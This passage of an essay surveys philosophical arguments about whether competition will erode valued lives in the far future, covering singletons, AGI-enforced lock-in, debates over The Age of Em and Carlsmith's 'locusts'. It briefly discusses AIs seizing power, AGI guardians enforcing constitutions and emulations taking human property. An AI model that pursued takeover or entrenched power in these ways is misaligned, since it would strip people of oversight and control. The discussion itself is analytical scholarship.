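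A pact can also worsen relations with outsiders. Members that limit their growth will fall behind neighbours that have not signed, just as a single restrained state would. If they pool their strength instead, they may frighten a neighbour into arming or attacking. An alliance that is about to become unbreakable looks like a rapidly rising power to outsiders. Fearon's account of preventive war then applies, and the best time to attack would be just before the members had finished binding themselves.

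### Norms among distant civilisations

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether something like agreement could exist between civilisations that never meet. His "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale of existence. Its members might be superintelligences, gods, civilisations that control galaxies, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

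Bostrom allows that the host's members might be in conflict, but suggests several ways they could come to share norms. Advanced societies might develop similar values. Civilisations that met could form norms as people do. Those that could not meet might predict one another's choices and base their own on those predictions, as the programs in a program equilibrium do after reading each other's code. Even members at war might all welcome an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

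Bostrom argues that we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms, much as a guest has reason to follow house rules. He therefore thinks any superintelligence we build should be a good "cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the others. He suspects that the host would care more about how cooperative a newcomer was than about what it wanted. Human values may be an advantage here, because most people would prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1% chance of using a hundred. In Fearon's model, this risk aversion widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

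*What can we say about the cosmic host?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five assumptions that the proposal needs. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some useful sense, at least some must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 17% chance that all five hold.

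The post also distinguishes norms from domination. If a rule holds only because a much stronger party can easily impose it, obeying may be prudent, but the moral reasons to obey are weaker. Coordination by prediction requires civilisations to reason alike, and those with separate origins may not. A civilisation would also have almost no evidence about how strangers in another galaxy reason, whereas two programs in a game can read each other's code exactly.

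Civilisations that do meet would have more evidence, but they might be able to verify only what happened near their shared border. Each could then keep every promise its neighbour could check, while competition continued as before in its interior.

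## Could a single world order or fixed institutions end the competition for good?

A single world order would remove the separate powers that, under a treaty, might cheat where the others cannot check. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says such an order must control the major features of its domain and prevent threats to itself.

### What a power without rivals could do

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom supposes that uncontrolled competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents and looks for a remedy. He argues that it is too late to stop more competitive types from arising, because some people alive today already have the dispositions that would spread. The alternative is to change the rules so that eudaemonic agents become the fitter type.

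The rules could ban minds that outsource their faculties or only work. Bostrom would rather tax them and subsidise the others, because a ban loses everything such minds produce. Suppose minds that keep time for play produce 80 units a day and minds that only work produce 100. If a ban leaves only the first type, average output is 80. If the two types are equally common, a tax of 10 on each worker can pay for a subsidy of 10 to each of the others. Everyone then has 90, so neither type has the resources to multiply faster than the other.

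A neighbouring country of pure workers would still produce 100 each and pull ahead, so only a singleton could keep such a policy permanently. Bostrom writes that a singleton has no outside competitors and so "no higher level at which evolutionary selection could gain foothold".

People who value eudaemonic lives could also pay for them without any government, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. More productive types might seize property or influence lawmakers. Eudaemonic agents might also change their values or have offspring who do not share them. If one in a thousand of their descendants lost those values each generation and nobody acquired them, about 37% would still have them after 1,000 generations, but fewer than one in 20,000 after 10,000. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want eudaemonic life to exist in the far future, but each could spend their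 money on something else because one contribution makes almost no difference.

In Bostrom's view, the singleton would need to restrain only those agents that reduce the total room for eudaemonic agents, and would not have to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere. He compares other agents to the many species that are harmless or useful to humans. The singleton could be a single government, a permanent alliance or a self-enforcing moral code.

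Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the ability to defeat every threat, so it follows almost automatically that a singleton could control evolution. Whether any real government, alliance or machine could meet that definition for long is a harder question.

### How one order might come about

The largest organisations have grown over time, from single cells to animal societies and from bands of foragers to states with over a billion people. Bostrom thinks a singleton is the logical end of this trend. Assadi finds the extrapolation reasonable but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

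Countries might unite voluntarily. Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into a global elite that could gradually become a kind of world government, and Assadi points to similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. But today's global institutions cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from those that seek weapons, but it has no army. A new religion or ideology might also unite the world. Someone in 600 AD asking whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

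Uneven growth could let one country conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi imagines a similar change taking a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95%. That would take about 50 years if the country grew at 13% a year and everyone else grew at 3%, or about 160 years if it grew at 3% and everyone else stagnated.

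A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could also be the first to claim the solar system's unowned resources. *How to make the future better* suggests that these could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. The leader might then outgrow everyone else without fighting.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, could suddenly make growth uneven. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. If its systems improved fast enough, the project could automate its economy, build an army and stop others from catching up. A private company is least likely to get that far, because its own government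 could take it over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

A change in military technology could have the same effect even if no country's wealth changed. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others did not, it might be able to conquer the world. Wealth already matters less where weapons are very destructive. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but Assadi thinks its political influence is far more than a twentieth of South Korea's. These routes to conquest don't work if several countries make the same advance at about the same time.

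Even a successful world government might make little difference in the long run. Assadi notes that one lasting a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

### Could AI make an order permanent?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would remove some of the main reasons institutions change: founders die, their successors disagree with them, and written constitutions leave out much of what their drafters meant. AGI systems need not age, and people could store a very detailed account of their values as digital data, or as a trained AI that understands those values. Error correction could keep the data intact for as long as somebody maintained the hardware.

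Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could use AGI to entrench a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution. It would then give this AGI control of the country, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution. Keeping copies of the AGI in many places would protect it from accidents.

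As the working systems learned and changed, the dominant power could reload the original to check whether their goals were still the same. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The dominant power could restore any system that failed the check to an earlier state.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it. They assume that its builders can give AGI the goals they intend. For a global order, they also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and equip it to defend itself. The institution could then pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless something outside it, such as an alien civilisation, overpowered it or its own goals required it to stop.

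Lock-in can happen without a singleton. A country could lock in a constitution within its own borders, and two countries could lock in a treaty if they built all their military and police AIs to uphold it and could inspect each other's systems. Definitions differ on whether a singleton is needed. *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they never change. *AGI and Lock-in* uses a broader definition, which requires only a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out, so endless competition could be locked in too.

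MacAskill gives further reasons to expect less change in future. People who lived indefinitely could keep power indefinitely. They could design successors who shared their values, or edit their own minds to keep their values fixed. Technological maturity would end the inventions that upset old regimes, and strong defences or a single dominant power could end conquest. MacAskill answers the objection that history has never settled down before by comparing it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always comes to rest. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

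That figure is a personal estimate, and much of the case for it rests on technologies nobody has built yet. Holden Karnofsky relied on a similar argument in a series of essays claiming that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of the series and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

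### How reliable would a permanent order have to be?

If an order has the same small chance p of failing each year, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^T, which equals one half when p is about 0.69/T. To have at least even odds of lasting a billion years, its yearly chance of failure must be no more than about 7 in 10 billion. A government with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting about 690 years.

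The requirement is stricter if any one of N settlements could overturn the whole order. If the settlements fail independently, each must be N times safer. The table gives the highest yearly chance of failure per settlement that still leaves the order an even chance of surviving.

| Time to last | 1 settlement | 1,000 settlements | 100 billion settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
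| 1 billion years | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 1 trillion years | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. For an order with a settlement at each star to have even odds of lasting a billion years without a rebellion, each settlement could rebel on average only once in about 10²⁰ years, or ten billion times the age of the universe.

Backups can sharply reduce these risks. Suppose three AI guardians protect the order. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and the others repair any that fails before the next year. The order falls only if all three fail in the same year, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A fourth guardian lowers this to one in a trillion, giving the order a 99.9% chance of lasting a billion years.

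But copies of one AI share every flaw in the original, so a single virus, argument or unforeseen situation might disable them all at once. If the chance of such a shared failure is one in a million each year, the order has a 50% chance of failing within about 690,000 years, however many guardians it has. Guardians of different designs would share fewer flaws, but they might disagree about what the constitution means.

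The yearly risk might also fall over time. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who have secured their power for 10 years use that time to secure it for another 20, then use those 20 to secure it for another 40, and so on.

Whether this makes their power permanent depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, the yearly risk still falls because the periods get longer. But the regime has only about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, and it is certain to fail eventually.

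### Rivalry inside the order

A world order without outside rivals would still have officials, factions and citizens who compete. Bostrom accepts that such an order, which he calls a singleton, would have to regulate its own affairs so that no internal challenge could overturn its constitution.

This would be difficult for a democracy, because if every person had one vote, a group that copied itself fast enough could win every election. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore propose giving each country in a governing coalition a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. They recognise that fixed shares could become very disproportionate. If two countries start equal and one doubles its population ten times while the other doesn't grow, each citizen of the larger country ends up with about a thousandth of the voting power of a citizen of the smaller one. The larger country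 would then have a grievance and perhaps enough workers and soldiers to act on it.

A dictator could avoid elections but would normally depend on officers who might overthrow him. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. The copies would start with his character, including his desire to rule, so they might want to replace him. AIs trained only to enforce a constitution would have less reason to compete for office.

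### Settlers out of reach

Hanson doubted that any government could police settlers moving away at close to the speed of light. Bostrom thinks this is at root a technical problem. The singleton could give every settler a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. Those laws would require settlers to pass this desire on to their offspring, and would require stricter checks on new settlers as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone wide settlement until it could do all this, and it would lose little by waiting unless rivals were close.

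But a chance of defection that approaches zero may not fall fast enough, as the regime with a 10% risk in every period shows. The sum of these chances over all settlements and generations must stay small. If the number of settlements doubled each generation, the chance of defection per settlement would have to fall by more than half each time.

Even settlers who sincerely obeyed the same law could also come to interpret it differently. The answer to a question sent across the Milky Way would take about 200,000 years to arrive, so settlers would have to decide unforeseen cases themselves, and different regions might develop incompatible versions of the law. Putting a copy of the original AGI in every settlement would limit this, unless the copies learned different things from local cases.

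The damage from one defection depends on the offence–defence balance. If loyal neighbours could contain a rebel settlement, the order would lose only one star, and each settlement would not need to be N times safer. The danger is much greater if a rebel could destroy the others or reach unclaimed space before them. A singleton would therefore be more secure after it had settled everything within reach than while it was still expanding.

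A singleton whose settlers all obeyed it would still face a threat from civilisations with separate origins. Even if it gave up growth for art and leisure, it would have to defend its borders against them.

### Decay without competition

A world order might also fail by gradually becoming less effective. Hanson thinks the "rot" he sees in human institutions also affects organisms, physical objects and software. Assadi notes that a world government's performance might decline because nothing would replace it, whereas competition normally replaces an old firm with a newer one.

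Exact copying does not fully answer this objection. An old program can be perfectly preserved and still become useless because the machines and programs around it have changed. A perfectly preserved constitution could likewise be a poor guide to a society its drafters did not foresee. MacAskill's partial answer is that surprises would be far rarer once technology had matured and AI could predict and manage most changes in the environment. But the order would first have to survive the period when technology was changing fastest.

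A world government might last even after it decayed, because it has no competitor to replace it the way a better firm takes customers from a badly run one. Decay would be dangerous mainly if people inside the government could exploit it. The government could try to stay effective by letting provinces compete and copying the most successful ones, but this would bring back selection among provinces and favour whatever traits scored well on the official measure of success.

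### Selection at every level

Carlsmith doubts that a world order could control selection at every level, and questions what it would mean to shut all of it down. The order would need great foresight to deal with internal conflict, unexpected events and value drift, and it should do so without preventing people from learning and growing.

A slight advantage, such as one that agents might gain by wanting power for its own sake, is hard to notice, but in a long-lasting order it has plenty of time to spread. Suppose a type of agent makes up 1% of a population and grows faster than the rest by one part in a million each year. It will become the majority in about 4.6 million years, less than half a percent of a billion years.

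Bostrom's proposal is less demanding than Carlsmith's question suggests. A world order could ignore selection among songs, recipes or business methods and act only when eudaemonic agents were losing resources they could have used. It could count the agents of each type and raise the tax whenever the eudaemonic share fell, without having to know why it had fallen or detect an advantage of one part in a million.

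Subsidising eudaemonic agents works only if officials can tell which agents are eudaemonic. A subsidy for conscious minds, for example, would go to any agent that passed the official test for consciousness. If some agents could pass without being conscious, and needed fewer resources to do so than conscious agents, selection would favour them. The recorded share of eudaemonic agents could then stay constant while the real ones disappeared.

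### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

Bostrom warned that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. In a 2008 chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat," which Assadi quotes, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that such a regime could be unusually stable. With no outside world for comparison, its elites would have no direct evidence that people could live better. It could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even protect it, because the rule "Avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

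Advanced technology could remove other weaknesses of dictatorships. The Soviet Union and China both became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died, but a ruler who did not age might never have a successor. MacAskill adds that a dictator who could design the population would not need to spy on it, because people would support the regime from the start. He also expects dictators to be more cruel than the average person and less likely to reconsider their values, since nobody could make them answer criticism.

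The arithmetic of how stable an order must be to last applies to tyrannies as well as to good orders, but Caplan's argument suggests that a tyranny could reach that stability more easily. A regime that wanted only to stay in power could forbid everything new, while an order meant to protect eudaemonic lives would have to let people learn, create and change.

A well-meaning order could also make a mistake permanent. If the great powers of 1700 had been able to lock in their values, slavery might still be legal. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill warned that fixing things forever could make errors permanent before anyone had noticed them. In his 2025 essay, he suggested this could happen even without a dictator. Max Planck thought that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. Moral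 progress may work the same way, and it might stop if parents could design children who agreed with them.

People who favour more central control often imagine the version they would like best, but Carlsmith points out that they could instead get a stagnant and incompetent order that, like a guild or monopoly, keeps out anyone who could do better. Assadi suggests that coordination among separate powers may be a more promising goal than a world government.

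### Minimal and temporary orders

Defenders of a single order reply that it need not control very much. Bostrom thinks a singleton could leave most lives undisturbed and permit experiments, because it could still intervene if an experiment threatened its constitution. But to intervene, it would have to watch anything that might become dangerous and remain stronger than anyone it might need to stop, and a later ruler could use those powers for other purposes.

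MacAskill and Hadshar suggest sharing this power and limiting its term. They would prefer a coalition of democracies to run the first AGI project if it might become a world government, so that the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. They argue that replacing a dictator with a coalition of a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while then adding the rest of humanity increases it less than a hundredfold. This comparison probably understates what excluded people would lose, since members of a coalition of similar countries may share many blind spots.

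They also worry that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. Countries outside the coalition would still receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the AI models or attack the project before it could dominate them.

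The coalition's arrangement would be explicitly temporary, and its members would have to renegotiate it after a set number of years, when AI could help them design something better. In principle, AGIs could end an order on schedule as reliably as they could lock one in. But the leaders would have to choose AGIs that would do this at the start and resist altering them later. They could instead use a short term in power to secure a longer one, a process called lock-in escape velocity.

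MacAskill and Hadshar cite as a precedent Intelsat, a satellite consortium that began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in the early 1970s. But no member of Intelsat could have used the consortium's satellites to conquer partners that asked for new terms. Members of a world order could protect themselves by keeping their own armies or AIs, but they would then remain separate powers that could start competing again.

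## How likely is a future shaped by competition, and would it be bad?

A world government, strong coordination or strong defences could each prevent competition from determining the future, but it's possible that none of them will develop. Assadi uses this possibility to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future.

### A lower bound

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

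The second and third factors are conditional, so anyone estimating them has to assume that the earlier remedies have failed. The values below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 33.6% |

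Without recommending any values, Assadi wants to show that dismissing an evolutionary future requires some very confident beliefs about how the world will develop. This is clearly true of someone who relies on a single remedy, since they would have to be 99% sure of it to bring the bound down to 1%. Someone who relies on all three needs less confidence in each, since the bound would be just under 1% if each remedy had a 79% chance of succeeding after the earlier ones had failed.

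The remedies may fail for related reasons, though. Powers too hostile to form a world government may also be too hostile to keep a treaty, which would raise the second factor. The third factor might fall, however, because strong defences make conquest difficult, so the absence of a world government is some evidence of strong defences. If this reduced the third factor in the first row from 0.5 to 0.3, the bound would drop from 12.5% to 7.5%.

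### Does the bound hold?

The formula gives a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three remedies are missing. The true probability could be higher, because a remedy might exist and still not help. For example, a world government could decline to ban the practices causing the trouble.

Patient imitation challenges this premise, because agents with other aims might preserve their values without any of the remedies by competing as hard as anyone now and pursuing those aims later. But they can turn to those aims only once they are safe, which requires one of the same three conditions: strong defence, the defeat of every rival, or a lasting agreement among the survivors. If none of these ever arrived, patient agents would go on saving resources forever. Their values would survive, but nobody would ever act on them, and hardly anyone would have chosen such a world.

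The premise looks weaker when a remedy is only partly in place. Powers with moderately good defences might be secure enough to spend half their income on what they value, even if they could never ignore their neighbours. Competition might also happen to reward what the original actors wanted, in which case the result would not count as evolutionary under Assadi's definition. To allow for these possibilities, one can multiply the bound by the chance that competition without the remedies would lead to an evolutionary future. If that chance is 80%, the 12.5% in the first row becomes 10%.

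Assadi separately adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out, or that uncontrolled AIs seize power, before an evolutionary future can begin. He multiplies the probability of that future by one minus this chance, so a 20% risk would also reduce 12.5% to 10%. This may lower the probability too much, because AIs that had seized power could keep competing with one another.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the whole question. The available figures, such as Hanson's for how widely his model of the space frontier will apply, are all for narrower claims. According to Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson also expected his book *The Age of Em* to be a useful guide to at least 10% of future situations, or 30% if its main assumptions held. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, which is an estimate of something close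 to Assadi's third factor. If that figure still held after the other two remedies had failed, the bound could be no higher than 20%.

### All work and no fun

A future that nobody chose could still be a good one. Evolution has produced consciousness, language and reason, and billions of people have become healthier and richer over the last few centuries. Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that evolution will therefore keep producing good outcomes. The name comes from Pangloss, the unfailing optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

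His first objection is that past success may have been luck, and we would see a record of success either way. Suppose that life dies out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9% of the planets where it starts. Every observer would still live on one of the other planets and look back on an unbroken history of progress. His second objection is that even a reliable trend can end.

Bostrom illustrates the second objection with the mindless outsourcers, whose world contains no conscious minds, and with a milder scenario he calls "all work and no fun", in which workers may be conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. The dispositions that make people enjoy art and games were useful to our ancestors, but the fittest workers in a future economy might do only "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", such as repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

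Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, but Bostrom doubts this for the same reasons he doubts display would preserve whole minds. One is that agents could prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting others inspect them. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. If some extravagant displays did survive, he thinks they might be ugly, like a toad's croak, rather than beautiful, like a nightingale's song.

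Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think either that competition will favour such lives by default or that it won't.

### The dispute over *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book describes a competitive future in much more detail. Employers copy a few exceptionally productive people, and wages fall to roughly the cost of running an emulation, so most emulations work most of the time. Alexander describes how an employer could keep them cheerful by giving one emulation a holiday every day, making a thousand copies of it each morning, working the copies for 24 hours and then deleting them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although about 99.9% of the emulations are at work at any moment.

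Hanson doesn't consider this world a dystopia. Its inhabitants would be poor, but they would not go hungry or fall ill, and they would live in comfortable virtual surroundings. Most would be copies of people who like working hard. He asks readers who dislike this world to first try to see it as a typical inhabitant would.

Alexander replies that the society in *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, little crime and full employment. He grants that our ancestors would have been horrified by us, but he doesn't think this means he must approve of whatever values come next. He is more worried about small changes to emulated minds. Employers could suppress their workers' sexual desire, give them the equivalent of a stimulant without side effects, and control their brains' reward centres. The workers would then neither have nor want any thoughts unrelated to their task.

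Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that world and what he calls an "ascended economy", an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. In such an economy, companies run by algorithms borrow from banks run by algorithms and sell to one another. It might grow very fast and even settle other planets, but nobody would be left to benefit. In a follow-up, Alexander conceded that many people had rightly questioned the idea, and tried to explain it further.

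In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson accuses Alexander of finding value only in leisure. He points out that Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays, which makes him the kind of person employers in an emulation economy would want to copy, pretty much as he is. Hanson also thinks many traits that look wasteful are useful. Breaks make even motivated workers more productive, and a wandering mind notices hidden problems. Workers who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships, which love and sex help maintain.

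Hanson's reply is fairly convincing for the first emulations, whose minds would be almost entirely human. He offers no assurances about the long term, when engineers might have removed the need for rest. The incentive to remove it would be strong. One reader of his reply noted that an emulation and its copies could take over a whole industry if they did the same work with 10% less processing power.

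Hanson's colleague Caplan (2016) expects the emulations to be slaves. Employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain, and could threaten the copies with pain. Unlike workers today, the copies could not quit in response. Caplan notes that even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb, and that this fear strongly motivated them.

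Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answers that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. He thinks the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody gets good work out of them by torture. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first brain scans would destroy the brain, so people who agreed to be scanned would expect decent treatment for their copies, and scanning anyone else would mean killing them against their will. He also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged 80% of what he found there to be wrong, while Hanson, working from Caplan's own list, counted only 63%.

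They also disagree about the biological humans, who would do almost no work in this world but would own much of it. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave humans alone, as we leave pensioners alone, because emulations and humans would depend on the same laws and financial system. Caplan objects that emulations would live through thousands of years in one human year. He estimates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. Over two years, about as long as Hanson expects the era to last, the chance would be 64%.

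Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. In a rejoinder, Caplan (2016) asked whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why. Caplan doesn't fear this outcome, because he expects real emulations to be too docile to revolt. Despite his criticisms, he hopes the age of emulations comes, but he considers it astronomically unlikely.

Hanson traces the dispute to a general belief that competition tends to make life hellish and that only contingent things, such as strong moral feelings, prevent this. The central question is whether the most productive workers would also have lives worth living. Hanson has the better evidence about human workers, but all of it comes from people whose employers could not edit their minds.

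### What might survive among the locusts?

Carlsmith considers a harsher world, in which selection constantly favours agents that value power and growth for their own sake. He called these agents "locusts", a name he came to regret because it suggests vermin. The usual fear is that everyone in such a world would converge on one efficient strategy that contained no joy or consciousness. Carlsmith suspects that the locusts would be better than that.

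Locusts that compete with intelligent rivals would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. They might be conscious as a result. Nobody understands what produces consciousness, but any sufficiently sophisticated mind that can examine its own thoughts and represent itself and the world may have some. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that agents need to win.

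Carlsmith is less hopeful about other good things. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but he finds this harder to believe. He doubts the view that beauty, such as a gazelle's, is just good design, because missiles are well designed and he doesn't find them very beautiful. Cooperation is often advantageous, so locusts might be kind to useful partners, but they would have less reason to be kind to the weak.

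A world of locusts might at least be varied, because competitors could keep adapting to one another as species do in an ecosystem. A universe full of paperclips is horrifying largely because it is the same everywhere. Beren Millidge gives a biological reason to expect variety among competitors. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the others. In what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, rivals gain by specialising against a type that becomes common, and types with unrelated strategies do better too.

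Millidge also argues that competition created much of what people now value. Cooperative groups beat individuals who fight one another, so selection favoured affection between allies and anger at cheats. Societies then turned these feelings into ideals such as justice and charity. He thinks competition has this effect when agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and can gain from trade.

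The agents must also be unable to calculate everything. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. AIs with enough computing power might calculate exactly when to betray a partner, and so not need general rules. If they could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible, and the feelings that evolved to prevent it would lose their purpose. AIs could also merge instead of trading. Millidge's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that cooperation will survive than that kindness will.

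Competition between states might also protect people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI used evolutionary game theory to argue that stable outcomes can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. This result is narrow, and a settled universe could contain many competing powers.

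A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that firms in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay. Two unconscious AIs, one that wanted staples and one that wanted paperclips, could trade efficiently and each get more of what it wanted, even if nobody in their world enjoyed anything.

Carlsmith's main, more general reason for pessimism is that power and goodness are different, even if they have often gone together. Strong selection for power tends to weaken that connection, because it rewards giving up some goodness whenever doing so brings more power. Locusts would also still have wars. Carlsmith compares their world to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. He thinks unconstrained competition could plausibly be bad enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

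### Reasons to welcome competition

A few writers see the growth of power as good in itself, or as leading to something good. Carlsmith reads Land as claiming that capitalism already aims at power for its own sake. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw evolution as progress towards a union with God that he called the Omega Point. He denied that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, because he believed God wants us to reach that point. Carlsmith rejects the worship of strength, but he is curious about Land's idea that intelligence has an inherent drive to keep growing.

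Hanson (2021), whose position is less mystical, explains in *On Evolved Values* that evolution selects brains that act roughly as if they wanted many descendants, although people rarely think of their goals that way. He predicts that, after enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly that they simply value having more descendants. This simple, abstract goal would guide them better in varied and changing environments than a collection of separate desires does. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, but says he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird.

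Hanson later changed his mind in part. *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. The rest of the mind might aim at having descendants while the conscious part sincerely professed nobler aims. Members of a highly competitive society could therefore sound idealistic, and their stated values would be poor evidence of how selection had shaped them.

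Hanson also thinks that too little selection is dangerous. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he argues that selection between whole cultures matters more than selection within them, but that the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply in the last few centuries, and famine and war destroy fewer of them. In his view, cultures keep changing, but selection no longer removes the harmful changes, so cultures drift in directions that may be harmful. Hanson interprets falling birth rates as a sign that the dominant world culture is becoming less able to sustain itself.

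In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson responds to people who don't mind if their way of life is maladaptive. He argues that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. He sees two possible solutions. Societies could let natural selection act strongly on cultures again, or find something else to guide cultural change. He expects both to be very hard and to require great sacrifices.

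This is a good argument that survival is necessary, but not that it is enough. A community devoted to music achieves nothing for music if it dies out, or if its descendants flourish because they gave up music.

### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Value erosion could meet the second condition even if the resulting world were pleasant. Assadi argues that the best possible future may be many times better than a good one, because possible futures differ enormously in how many people they contain and how well those people live. If the best future were a thousand times better, settling for the good one would lose 99.9% of the possible value. Fitness and goodness may be correlated, but Assadi thinks it would be strange to assume they match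 perfectly.

By this standard, most futures might be catastrophes, including many that people chose. A world government with mediocre aims could also be a thousand times less valuable than the ideal. Whether to resist competition therefore depends on how a competitive future compares with the alternatives people could realistically bring about, not on whether it meets the definition of a catastrophe. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

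### Can anyone prevent it?

Assadi measures how tractable the problem is by how much the best reasonable effort would reduce the risk:

Tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort to stop it)

The lower bound gives a rough idea of how much improving one remedy could help. If each remedy has a 50% chance of failing, raising the chance of strong coordination from 50% to 60% cuts the bound from 12.5% to 10%. If the other two remedies are each 90% likely to fail, the same improvement cuts it from 40.5% to 32.4%. Work on one remedy therefore matters most when the others are very likely to fail.

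But Assadi suspects that such efforts would achieve little compared with work on more immediate dangers. People worry about value erosion because they think competition shapes history more than decisions do. If they are right, a decision to stop competition may not have much effect either.

Efforts to stop value erosion could also increase other risks. A world government, for instance, might become a permanent tyranny. Strong defences could create a similar risk on a smaller scale, because a power that no outsider can threaten could mistreat its own inhabitants without fear of intervention.

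In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson instead advises people who care about the far future to work within competition by asking which kinds of groups will be competing, which of them to join and how to help them win. One reader disagreed, arguing that if competition will be intense, the world will end up in much the same state whatever anyone does now, so people should plan for the futures in which competition is weak.

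The reader's argument assumes that intense competition has only one stable outcome, or a few very similar ones. If competition has several different stable outcomes, as it might when each strategy's success depends on which others are common, early choices could help determine which one arises. People could then influence even a highly competitive future, for example through the values they gave the first minds able to copy themselves.
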